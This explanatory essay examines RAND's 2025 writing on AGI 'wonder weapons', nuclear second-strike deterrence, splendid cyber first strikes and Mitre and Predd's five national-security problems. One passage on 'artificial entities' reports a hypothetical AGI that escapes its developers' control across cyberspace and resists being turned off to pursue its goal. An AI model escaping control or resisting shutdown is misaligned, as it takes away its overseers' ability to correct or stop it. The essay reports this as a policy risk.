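# RAND on AGI "wonder weapons" as a US national security problem

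## What is a wonder weapon, and why does nuclear retaliation set the standard for one?

Researchers at RAND use the term "wonder weapon" for a suddenly available capability that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that has studied nuclear strategy for the US Air Force since the early Cold War. In February 2025, two of its researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, published a paper on five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pose for US national security, and listed wonder weapons first. They were concerned about first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for the first state to obtain a technology.

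AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. RAND uses the term this way. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, spoke of "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence". The definition covers both a system about as able as a good engineer and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The stranger the imagined weapon, the more it depends on AI at the superhuman end of that range.

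The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define the superhuman end of AGI capability. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he calls phrases like "vastly exceeds human capabilities" placeholders. He warns that if we assume AGI can do anything physics allows, there are infinitely many threats to fear and we can say nothing sensible about policy. It therefore helps to decide in advance what a weapon would have to do to count as decisive.

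### The German precedent

"Wonder weapon" translates the German *Wunderwaffe*, the name Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry gave to a range of new weapons during the Second World War. From 1942, as the war turned against Germany, the government increasingly promised its people inventions that would reverse this.

Some of these weapons were remarkable engineering. The V-1 was the first cruise missile, the V-2 the first ballistic missile, and the Me 262 the first jet fighter to enter service. Germany fired V-1s and V-2s at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945 but still lost the war. Most of the other projects never got beyond a prototype or a drawing, like the *Ratte*, a 1,000-tonne tank that Germany cancelled in early 1943. The leadership rushed some promising designs into production, including the Panther tank and the Type XXI submarine, but the results disappointed because engineers had tested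 too little or factories had planned badly. The historian Michael Neufeld concluded that the Reich had spent a great deal of money and expertise, and killed many forced and slave labourers, on exotic devices that brought it little or no advantage.

In German today, a *Wunderwaffe* is a cure-all, and people mostly use the word ironically. The irony comes from Germany's wonder weapons of the Second World War, which arrived too late, in too small numbers, or with too many faults. They included the world's first ballistic missile, but it did not give Germany a way to win. Mitre uses the phrase without irony to mean a weapon that appears suddenly and works. Of that war's inventions, the American atomic bomb came closest to this description, which has become so hard to meet because several countries now have atomic bombs.

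### Second strike, in one example

Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary mainly because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's armed forces, more than because of the size of the explosion. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on how its army, economy and alliances compared with the invader's. That comparison matters much less for a state with usable nuclear weapons.

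Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power backed it. North Korea can deter an invasion without such an ally, provided that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an American attack for it to hit back. This is called second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal do not take that capability away. Fearon adds that they also have not given the United States any noticeable power to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

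A splendid first strike would remove the threat of retaliation. It is a nuclear attack that destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that no serious retaliation follows. Some invented numbers illustrate how demanding that is. Suppose North Korea has 50 warheads on 50 separate launchers, and an American attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the rest. On average, two or three warheads survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 60 percent. To be 95 percent sure of facing no retaliation, the United States would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per launcher. Nobody can rehearse such an operation against the real target.

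That calculation treats each launcher as a separate problem, but a single successful attack could stop them all from firing. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems through which leaders order and direct nuclear forces. An attacker who disabled North Korea's NC3 would keep the order to fire from reaching any of its 50 launchers. During the Cold War, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recognized this danger and held that a control system has to survive the attack it is meant to deter. The warheads would still be there after an attack on NC3, and the attacker would have to destroy or seize them before the other side found another way to send the order. Whether AGI could do any of this against a real nuclear power is a separate and much-disputed question.

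If the United States had a swarm of drones that could destroy the North Korean army in an afternoon without the loss of one American soldier, Kim Jong Un would still have his warheads, and he would have less to lose by using them. The drones would not reduce the risk of a nuclear attack on American or allied cities, and the United States would have to accept that risk to march on Pyongyang. A weapon that leaves a nuclear power able to retaliate is therefore not decisive against it, however well the weapon performs on the battlefield.

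According to Fearon, wars between major powers used to resemble wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. An intense crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by inflicting limited nuclear damage, and the side that cares more about the prize may outbid the stronger one.

The auction is meant to explain how North Korea's threat to retaliate could be credible even if retaliation would be suicidal, since a state can raise the risk for everybody without promising its own destruction. Kim plausibly cares more about keeping power than the United States cares about removing him. Fearon accepts that this argument gets weaker as the stakes shrink. He expects that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield may be able to take land from opponents without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory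 from opponents that have them, much as the early adoption of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. So a weapon could win an important regional war and still not let its owner dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival on matters the rival considers vital.

### RAND and the bombers

RAND's part in this thinking began in the summer of 1951, when Air Force headquarters staff asked how well the American bomber force would survive an atomic attack. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined where the United States should base its bombers between 1956 and 1961. They measured the distances from each base to its targets, its supplies and the points from which an enemy could attack it. They also estimated how many bombers the Air Force would lose on the ground.

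RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) turned to bases at home and the missiles that RAND expected the Soviet Union to have by 1960 or 1961. It concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from mounting a retaliatory strike of any size, even though its assumptions favoured the United States. It rated Soviet strength below the official intelligence estimates and American readiness above what tests suggested. The bombers of Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for retaliation, were kept on a few soft and barely defended bases. The radar warning system had large gaps, crews responded too slowly even to evacuate, and a follow-up raid could stop any aircraft that got away.

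In official war games, by contrast, the Soviet attack devastated the United States, and the United States then devastated the Soviet Union. RAND's staff gave these games no weight as a measure of the US ability to retaliate, because the organisers had mostly fixed the amount of warning beforehand, whereas a real enemy would do everything possible to reduce it.

The staff called it "wrong" to believe that a larger or better force deters simply by being larger or better. One atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets. A large unprotected force would also invite attack, because the enemy could win by striking first but not otherwise. The staff recommended some fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, shelters, quicker alerts and alternate airfields, at a cost of about 5 percent of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. In RAND's *The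 Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter summarised the argument by writing that deterrence takes "a capability to strike second".

These studies show that a state can lose its second-strike force. By RAND's estimate, the United States was on course to be without one, and the enemy would have needed only bombers and early missiles to exploit this. But the repair cost little compared with the force it protected, which is some reason to expect that a state whose deterrent is threatened by a new technology will find ways to restore it, if it notices in time.

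The 1956 staff also did not consider an attacker's uncertainty enough protection. They wanted to know how big the gamble was and what alternatives the attacker had. They recalled that Japanese planners in 1941 had debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most thought the lower figure more likely, and Japan attacked anyway. The arithmetic about North Korea's launchers makes a splendid first strike look nearly hopeless for an attacker who insists on near-certainty, but a desperate government may accept much worse odds.

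Not everyone at RAND emphasized striking second. Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, argued that deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the United States is able and willing to strike *first*, with weapons that can destroy the enemy's means of retaliation. He thought a protected second-strike force strengthened this deterrence. On his view, the ability to disarm an opponent is worth seeking, and a wonder weapon that could do so would help deterrence. The 1956 staff instead thought the military situation was stable above all because it was possible to protect one's own force.

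### The AGI work, its funders and its publications

RAND still works mainly for governments. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. About 39 percent came from the Air Force, the Army, the office of the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense until 2025), and other national security agencies. Private companies supplied $2.9 million.

RAND's work on AGI has a different source of funding. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to ask how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They call the timelines uncertain but accept AGI as a technically credible possibility, because assuming otherwise would leave the country without ideas if it arrived. The Initiative has since become a permanent unit, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics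 of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of crisis simulations for officials, company leaders and academics. RAND lists Predd as the Center's director, and Mitre heads the division it belongs to.

RAND pays for this research out of operating income and philanthropic gifts. Kreps and colleagues list those who had given or recommended gifts as of September 2025: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy made one gift of $6 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he allocated it to the centre that then housed the Initiative. Open Philanthropy classed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI.

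RAND states that its donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, but this doesn't address how much their money affects which subjects RAND studies. Some of these donors give because they think advanced AI may be dangerous, and RAND would quite possibly study AGI less without them. Their funding may therefore help explain why RAND is studying the question, but it isn't evidence against any particular answer.

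The February 2025 paper is a perspective, published in RAND's Expert Insights series. In the standard notice for the series, which accompanies Nguyen (2025), *Student Veterans and the 90/10 Rule*, for instance, RAND describes the contents as "perspectives on timely policy issues". It describes its research reports as presenting research findings and objective analysis, and says they all undergo "rigorous peer review". RAND puts its research products in general through quality assurance, as it explains in *Research Integrity*, so a perspective is not a blog post. But it can be an informed argument with no experiment, model or data behind it.

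The Expert Insights label covers different kinds of work. The volume that contains Fearon's chapter also carries it, and the volume's editors checked spelling and edited lightly for consistency and readability, but otherwise printed the papers as submitted. RAND's website files Mitre's Senate testimony under the same label, although the testimony carries a note that it is not a research publication and that the opinions are his alone.

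*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a full research report, summarises six runs of a game in which China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Peer reviewers could judge whether the report properly described the players' discussions and decisions, but they could not settle whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage. The players wanted the US government to be able to find that out.

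## What did RAND say about wonder weapons in 2025?

In their February 2025 paper, Mitre and Predd compare AI with nuclear fission. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Mitre and Predd argue that this revealed a clear technical path to a new weapon, and that AI has had no such moment. Companies keep producing more capable models, but no single result shows how to turn a better model into a decisive weapon.

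The physics of fission illustrates a clear path. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, about 80 rounds of doubling will split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235. That takes about a millionth of a second and releases roughly as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT. Experimenters in Paris and New York confirmed the extra neutrons in early 1939. Physicists could then say what a fission bomb would do and why it ought to work, but not whether anyone could separate enough uranium-235 to build one. The United States first tested a bomb in July 1945.

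Scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States each realised that an atomic bomb might be possible, according to *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a post on the research blog Windows on Theory. Physicists abroad later guessed that the United States had a large atomic project because their American colleagues had stopped publishing. This complicates the idea of a first-mover advantage. If an AI result ever points to a weapon as plainly as fission did, and its discoverers publish it, every well-funded laboratory will understand what it means, so the first mover would need a lead in building the weapon. With the atomic bomb, that lead lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949.

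Mitre and Predd described the pace of AGI's emergence and the world that would follow as "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty". Seven months later, in the introduction to the volume that contains Fearon's chapter, they and their fellow editors wrote that several contributors describe a race towards "an undefined AGI-enabled weapon capability", in the wording given by Kreps and colleagues.

### The weapons Mitre and Predd imagined

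As his example, Mitre asked senators to imagine a cyberattack capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that it provides "a splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts the splendid first strike of nuclear strategy, but here the enemy loses the ability to retaliate by cyberattack, and Mitre did not say that it would also lose its missiles.

To carry out such an attack, the attacker's AI would first look for unknown flaws in the software that the enemy's hackers and their commanders depend on. It would then write code to exploit those flaws, enter the networks and stay hidden while it worked out which machines the enemy needed to launch its own attacks. The attacker would disable all of those machines at nearly the same time, since an enemy with any warning could disconnect them or use them.

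Getting every one of them would be the hard part. The enemy may already have planted malicious code in American power or telephone networks, and that code may run on a timer or need only a short signal from a laptop in a third country. To rule out retaliation, the attacker would also have to find everything hidden in its own networks.

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. If the world has about 30 million programmers, the top 1 percent are 300,000 people, so the model would be equivalent to more than three times as many as exist. Mitre said this could significantly disrupt the balance between offence and defence in cyberspace, but he did not say which side would gain. Such a model could also repair flaws in American software before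 anyone exploited them. A splendid first cyber strike therefore depends on one country having the model well before its rival has used something similar to fix its own systems.

Mitre and Predd also imagine an AGI that plans and predicts far better than human staffs. At a June 2025 briefing in the speaker series of Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that draws on outside experts, Mitre spoke of tools that could accurately predict the outcomes of complex scenarios, though he said none existed at the time. A commander with such a tool might know which units the enemy would commit to a battle and when its supplies would run short.

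Fearon gives reasons to doubt that any computer could do this. Suppose a general tosses a coin in a private room to choose between two lines of attack. An AGI on the other side lacks the information to predict the toss, so it can't know the result before the order goes out. Wars also depend on so many interacting events that Fearon compares forecasting them to predicting next week's winning lottery number. His other objection, in Kreps and colleagues, is that it would be very hard to tell whether an AGI's forecasts were better than a human's or badly misleading. Nobody has real data on a war between the United States and China, so any forecast of one would rest on simulations full of simplifying assumptions.

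These objections weaken the case for prediction more than the case for planning. An AGI might well find a better way to move fuel, ammunition and aircraft across the Pacific, and the military could test the AGI's schedules in peacetime exercises. That would be a real advantage, but it would probably come from many small improvements rather than the single breakthrough that "wonder weapon" implies.

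Advanced autonomous weapons are a third possibility in Mitre and Predd's paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists "massive autonomous drone swarms" among the weapons that powerful AI might make possible. Its list draws on both Mitre and Predd's paper and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, so not every item is RAND's.

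Fearon uses drone swarms to show how much work separates a brilliant idea from a working weapon. Even if an AGI designed an extremely effective swarm, people would still have to build the factories, set up production and settle a thousand small matters of policy. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the swarm in a war. People in different parts of these organisations want different things and know things that others don't, and Fearon sees this as a hard limit that more intelligence doesn't remove. A swarm could appear suddenly only if something also made production sudden, which Amadori and colleagues list separately as the automation of key industries.

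One of the examples is the "fog-of-war machine", which makes battlefield information untrustworthy. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes one in more detail. In its scenario, a superintelligent AI splices fake imagery into a satellite feed, sends malicious inputs to automated detection systems and creates deepfakes that perfectly mimic key people in a country's nuclear chain of command.

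Researchers at RAND were working on related ideas years before the AGI paper. They submitted *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019) in response to a call for ideas from the heads of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. They were interested in leaving an enemy unable to believe anything, whereas ordinary deception tries to make an enemy believe something false, such as that an army will land at Calais. A military would use AI to design a picture of the battlefield that makes no sense to humans or machines, then create it with decoys, fake radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment, so that sensors costing billions of dollars would collect data nobody could interpret.

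Software that detects deepfakes would probably be of little help, according to War on the Rocks. The software compares a suspect signal with genuine ones, and the deceiver would give the enemy as few genuine examples as possible. The deceiver could also add the telltale flaws of a deepfake to its real signals, so that the enemy would discard real signals along with fake ones.

A fog-of-war machine would work against some of the other weapons, because campaign-planning AGI and drone swarms both depend on locating the enemy's forces. A country that came second in the race to AGI but had a good fog-of-war machine might deny the leader much of the benefit of coming first. Modern War Institute expects AI to speed up the old contest between hiding and finding without settling it, and any decisive lead to be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time". That makes the fog-of-war machine more useful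 for defense than attack, and it counts somewhat against the idea that a wonder weapon would bring a lasting advantage.

### Three assumptions and a piece of advice

Mitre and Predd recognise that their scenario can happen only if AGI emerges suddenly, its implications for national security are extreme, and a military adopts it rapidly.

Suddenness matters because a slow arrival would give rivals time to copy the technology or prepare for it. Amadori and colleagues describe one way a small lead could quickly become a large one. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, and the gap keeps growing. They call the view built on this mechanism the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters predict that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise all its opponents easily. Mitre and Predd say only that a decisive first-mover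 advantage is possible.

Even a sudden breakthrough might go unrecognised for a while, and a government can't exploit a lead until it knows it has one. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, yet some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the American monopoly was over. Modern War Institute expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and thinks people may accept only gradually that they have it.

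On the second assumption, the testimony gives some idea of what Mitre meant by "extreme". Mitre said that a first-mover advantage could disrupt the military balance "in key theaters" (regions where a war takes place, such as the western Pacific), create many proliferation risks and speed up the technological race. Losing the military balance in such a region would be very serious for the United States and its allies, but it is much less than the world domination that some supporters of the dominance doctrine have in mind.

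Rapid adoption is hard to reconcile with another part of Mitre and Predd's framework. Discussing shifts in the balance of power, Mitre told the Senate that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. If that holds for AGI, the United States could invent a capability and a better-organised rival could benefit more from it. A wonder weapon would have to be an exception, so easy to adopt that its inventor gains the advantage before anyone else can learn to use it.

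Of the four weapons, the cyberattack comes closest to such an exception. It is software, which its owner can copy in minutes and run on existing computers. A drone swarm needs factories, and a planning system needs commanders who trust it enough to change how they fight.

All three assumptions have to be true. If each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent. An AGI powerful enough to have extreme consequences might also help a military adopt it, which would raise the probability. But commanders might hesitate to stake a war on an extraordinary weapon that nobody had ever used, which would lower it.

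Because of this uncertainty, Mitre and Predd advise the United States not to assume that a wonder weapon is imminent, but to be ready to seize the advantage if one becomes possible. As a practical step, Mitre said in the video accompanying his testimony that the government should look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". This would require running AI with enough computing power and on the right networks, and letting military operators experiment with it.

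The advice is reasonable, but it leaves open how much to spend. A very large prize with an unknown probability can justify almost any budget, and a government that prepares hard enough to seize an advantage is already racing for it. Fearon does set a limit, judging that neither a decisive wonder weapon nor an AGI-driven shift in the global balance of power is likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks.

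### The other four problems

Mitre and Predd call the second item on their list systemic shifts, meaning changes in the balance of power. These could happen without a single decisive weapon, because militaries adopting AGI at scale could change what Mitre called the building blocks of military competition. His examples were the contests between hiders and finders, precision and mass, and centralised and decentralised command. If AI made cheap drones good enough, for instance, mass might start to beat precision, and a country that had invested in a few superb aircraft would gradually become weaker relative to its rivals.

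Empowered nonexperts are people who could use AGI as a "malicious mentor" to explain, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre accepted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. But he warned that advances in related fields are making such weapons easier to build, and that AI agents may carry out some of the tasks.

Mitre and Predd use "artificial entities" to mean AGI systems that act independently enough to count as actors in world affairs. Mitre's example is an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' control and operates across cyberspace. It might do harm by behaving in ways its designers didn't intend. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because that would keep it from reaching its goal.

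The last problem is instability. Countries and companies racing towards AGI could cause a conflict they were trying to deter, and their beliefs about each other's progress could matter as much as the progress itself.

Fearon's ranking of the five problems differs considerably from Mitre and Predd's order. In Kreps and colleagues, he argues that policymakers should pay more attention to empowered nonexperts, and to some extent instability, than to wonder weapons or systemic shifts. He says he has no considered view on artificial entities. His main worry is that individuals and small groups will get biological and chemical weapons and run influence campaigns that destroy trust within a society. He thinks the United States and China might both want to prevent that, but that cooperation would be extremely difficult because so many AI capabilities have peaceful uses.

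### How a cyber weapon could help criminals

At the June briefing, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. The cyber example shows how this might happen. Suppose the United States decides to build the tool for a splendid first cyber strike before China does. Its engineers train a model to find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A company selling a public chatbot would want it to refuse such requests, but the government's model has to comply.

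The government then follows Mitre's advice and gives its operators the model. Each new team, contractor and data centre gives a spy or a disgruntled employee another chance to copy it. Unlike a stolen warhead, which can be used only once, a stolen model could keep finding new flaws for as long as the thief had computers to run it on. It would be more useful to a criminal than the malicious mentor in Mitre's testimony, because it would do the work as well as explain it.

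Harm could follow even if nobody stole the model. Chinese military networks run some of the same commercial software as American hospitals and banks. To keep its weapon working, the United States would have to keep quiet about the flaws it found in that software, leaving them open to anyone else who found them. Something like this has happened on a small scale. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

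The United States could reduce the danger by limiting access to the model, guarding it more closely and telling software companies about the worst flaws. The first two steps would slow the programme, and the weapon could no longer use any flaw that a company repaired. A government that feared losing the race would be tempted to skip these precautions. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the volume containing Fearon's chapter, argues that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible among AI companies.

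### What Mitre told the Senate

Mitre testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the paper came out. In his three-page written testimony, he kept the paper's five problems in the same order and repeated its claim that AGI is plausible but uncertain. Of the paper's four weapons, he kept only the cyberattack. He left out better planning and prediction, autonomous weapons and the fog-of-war machine, as well as the comparison with fission.

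Much of this is probably because he was testifying to a cybersecurity subcommittee. He chose examples elsewhere in the testimony to suit that audience too. His example of a dangerous weapon that nonexperts might build is "virulent cyber malware", and the AGI that escapes control does so across cyberspace.

But when Mitre told senators that AGI "might" produce a wonder weapon, he also left out the three assumptions that would have to hold and the advice not to treat such a weapon as imminent. The closest he came to a qualification was saying that adoption tends to matter more than being first, but he said this about systemic shifts, not wonder weapons.

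In the video, Mitre shortened the argument further. He still spoke of a "splendid" first cyber strike but no longer explained that "splendid" means it would disable the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. He also left out the remark about adoption.

Mitre ended the written testimony by proposing the five problems as a rubric for judging how the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. A senator could use the rubric to check whether the strategy mentioned wonder weapons, but would also have needed the paper's three assumptions to judge whether it gave them the right weight.

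## Did RAND claim that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence?

Mitre did not tell the Senate that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. He used the word "nuclear" once in his written testimony, to compare the tensions of a race to AGI with those of the nuclear arms race. He described a cyberattack that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike" in the passage on wonder weapons. Such an attack would prevent an enemy from hacking back, but Mitre made no claim about the enemy's missiles, submarines or bombers.

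The February paper, from which he drew the testimony, has more examples, but none is a strike on nuclear forces either. Better planning, autonomous weapons and a fog-of-war machine could each help in a war between nuclear powers without destroying a warhead or blocking a launch order. The scenario in which AI impersonates people in a nuclear chain of command came from the Modern War Institute's essay. Mitre and Predd's comparison with fission is about how clearly a scientific result can point to a weapon. A reader can accept it and still expect every nuclear arsenal to survive AGI.

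Fearon's criticism fits this reading. In Kreps and colleagues, he writes that policy discussions routinely begin by suggesting that AGI could have effects comparable to those of the nuclear revolution. His examples are a report by Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. He quotes Mitre and Predd only for their list of five problems.

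A listener could still easily come away with a stronger claim, because Mitre borrowed "splendid" from nuclear strategy. But his version removes only one means of retaliation, and governments don't have to retaliate in kind. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government said it might answer "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on its nuclear command and control, with nuclear weapons. A state that had lost its ability to retaliate with cyberattacks could also respond with nuclear weapons.

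Mitre also called the weapon "decisive" without saying what kind of war it would decide. A cyberattack that crippled one side's forces might decide a war over Taiwan, for example, but not a war against a nuclear power fighting for its survival.

### What the hedges commit the authors to

Mitre told senators that AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon. He was claiming only that such a weapon is possible, which would be true whether the chance were one in a thousand or nine in ten. Disproving the claim would require proving that no such weapon can exist.

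The "might" applies only to whether AGI would produce the weapon. Mitre then describes an imaginary weapon that works perfectly, with no doubt about whether one piece of hidden enemy code survives. Someone who thinks AGI will probably bring much better cyberattacks can still think this one very unlikely, because an attack can be much better than current ones without being one that "completely disables" its target.

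Mitre's five problems are possibilities that he thinks the government should consider, and he introduces each one with "might" or "could". His sentence just before the list sounds more like a report of findings: "Our work has revealed that AGI presents five hard national security problems."

Mitre's testimony hedges in another way, by giving no probability for either AGI or the weapon. He called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and its pace "uncertain and hotly debated". This commits him only to thinking the chance is high enough, given the stakes, to justify planning, and that chance can be very low. Suppose the government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if a rival obtained a wonder weapon. The spending would be worthwhile at any probability above one in a thousand. Someone could therefore agree with the testimony whether they put the chance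 at 1 percent or 50 percent.

RAND researchers sometimes make firmer claims. In July 2025, Mitre and three colleagues published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The "probably" in the title puts the chance of such a war below one half. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and one of those colleagues, goes further in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Events could prove him wrong, so his statement is more informative than a claim about what "might" happen.

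Mitre and Predd advise the United States to be ready to seize the advantage if a wonder weapon becomes possible. This conditional advice leaves open whether one ever will, but it implies that the United States should pursue the weapon rather than, for instance, seek an agreement with China that neither country will build it. It also assumes that officials would recognise the opportunity in time.

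How alarming this advice is depends on the weapon. Being ready to acquire a superb hacking tool is fairly ordinary military planning, but being ready to acquire a weapon that could disarm Russia or China would mean preparing for a nuclear first-strike capability, which both countries would have strong reasons to stop. Mitre and Predd's general idea of a wonder weapon is broad enough to include both kinds.

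Mitre made no claim about nuclear forces in the testimony, so these hedges don't show how likely he thinks it is that those forces would survive AGI. His "might" is not a cautious prediction that AGI will end nuclear deterrence, nor does his silence imply he is confident that it won't.

### From a cyber strike to a disarmed nuclear state

Suppose the United States carries out a splendid first cyber strike on the North Korea of the earlier example, which has 50 warheads on 50 launchers, and North Korea can no longer attack anyone's computers. The United States would still have to do most of the work of disarming the country.

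An AGI would first need to get into nuclear command systems. Unlike hackers' computers, which must connect to outside networks to attack anything, these systems can operate without the internet. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists this among the reasons to doubt that even superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. A state can thoroughly "air-gap" its command systems, or physically separate them from other networks. The attacker would then need another way in, such as a corrupted component or a disloyal technician.

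Once inside, the attacker would have to block every route an order to fire could take, and worry about commanders who didn't need an order. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, recount that the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would launch its surviving missiles automatically if it could not contact the country's leaders. The Soviet government seems to have rejected this in favour of Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field. An attacker who cut the leadership's communications in a state with a system like that might set off the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

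Success here would only give the attacker time, and they would still have to destroy the weapons or, as Fearon adds, overthrow the government. Malicious code might instead damage the launchers, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Fearon expects the damage would probably be temporary too, although repairs could take a long time.

The attacker must therefore still find and hit 50 launchers, many of which may be moving. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model of this problem. Even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is when firing at it will not know where it will be when the warhead arrives. If the warhead takes ten minutes, for example, a launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost 7 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. In the model, covering one launcher at that flight time takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads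 or five 100-kiloton W76s. Fifty launchers would take 150 W88s, and the attacker would have to locate all 50 at nearly the same moment.

Shorter flight times make the task much easier. In the same model, one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby are enough for each launcher, and if the flight takes only a few minutes, even conventional weapons could work. But the attacker would have to move those forces close to the enemy's territory, where the enemy might well see them and conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Even then, Geist and Lohn expect the opportunity to attack to last only minutes.

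A cyberattack on North Korea's hackers provides almost none of this. The engineering skill behind it might help with some of the later steps, especially getting into the command system, and whoever had an AGI capable of the attack would presumably use it for the other steps too, so the connection should be taken seriously. But showing that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence requires a separate argument about submarines, launchers and radio links. Mitre did not make that argument, and Fearon and Geist both think it would not hold for a well-prepared opponent.

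### What RAND published in 2018

Seven years before the AGI paper, RAND researchers Geist and Lohn wrote that AI could let a country win a nuclear war by ending mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any all-out nuclear attack would bring retaliation that destroyed the attacker's society. This is much closer to what people might expect to find in Mitre's testimony. But Geist and Lohn were writing about AI in general, and they treated this outcome as the most extreme possibility. Their main concern was that AI could make war more likely without ending mutual assured destruction, by casting doubt on whether a state would retaliate at some level of conflict.

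The study was based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 on the period up to 2040. Sixteen people attended the first, in Santa Monica, many of them RAND researchers. They worked through four imagined crises: a Russia with a large lead in nuclear arms, a China that had reached parity with the United States and Russia, a war in which Pakistan successfully used tactical nuclear weapons against an Indian invasion, and a collapsing North Korea that attacked its neighbours. The participants assumed that weapons would change slowly, because militaries take a long time to buy them, and that AI would change much faster. They seemed to agree that adding advanced AI to those weapons would be destabilising. They also proposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising one to counter it.

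At the second workshop, in San Francisco, 19 people discussed whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one AI learns to produce fakes good enough to fool another. The group argued that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to deception, so a state could use similar methods to hide its launchers.

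RAND also asked 15 people at the third workshop, in Arlington, how they would protect nuclear forces from an AI that searched for them. The group, which included officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, suggested attacking the AI's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. A tracking system needs a constant supply of data, and a satellite or radio link may be easier to disable than a well-guarded computer.

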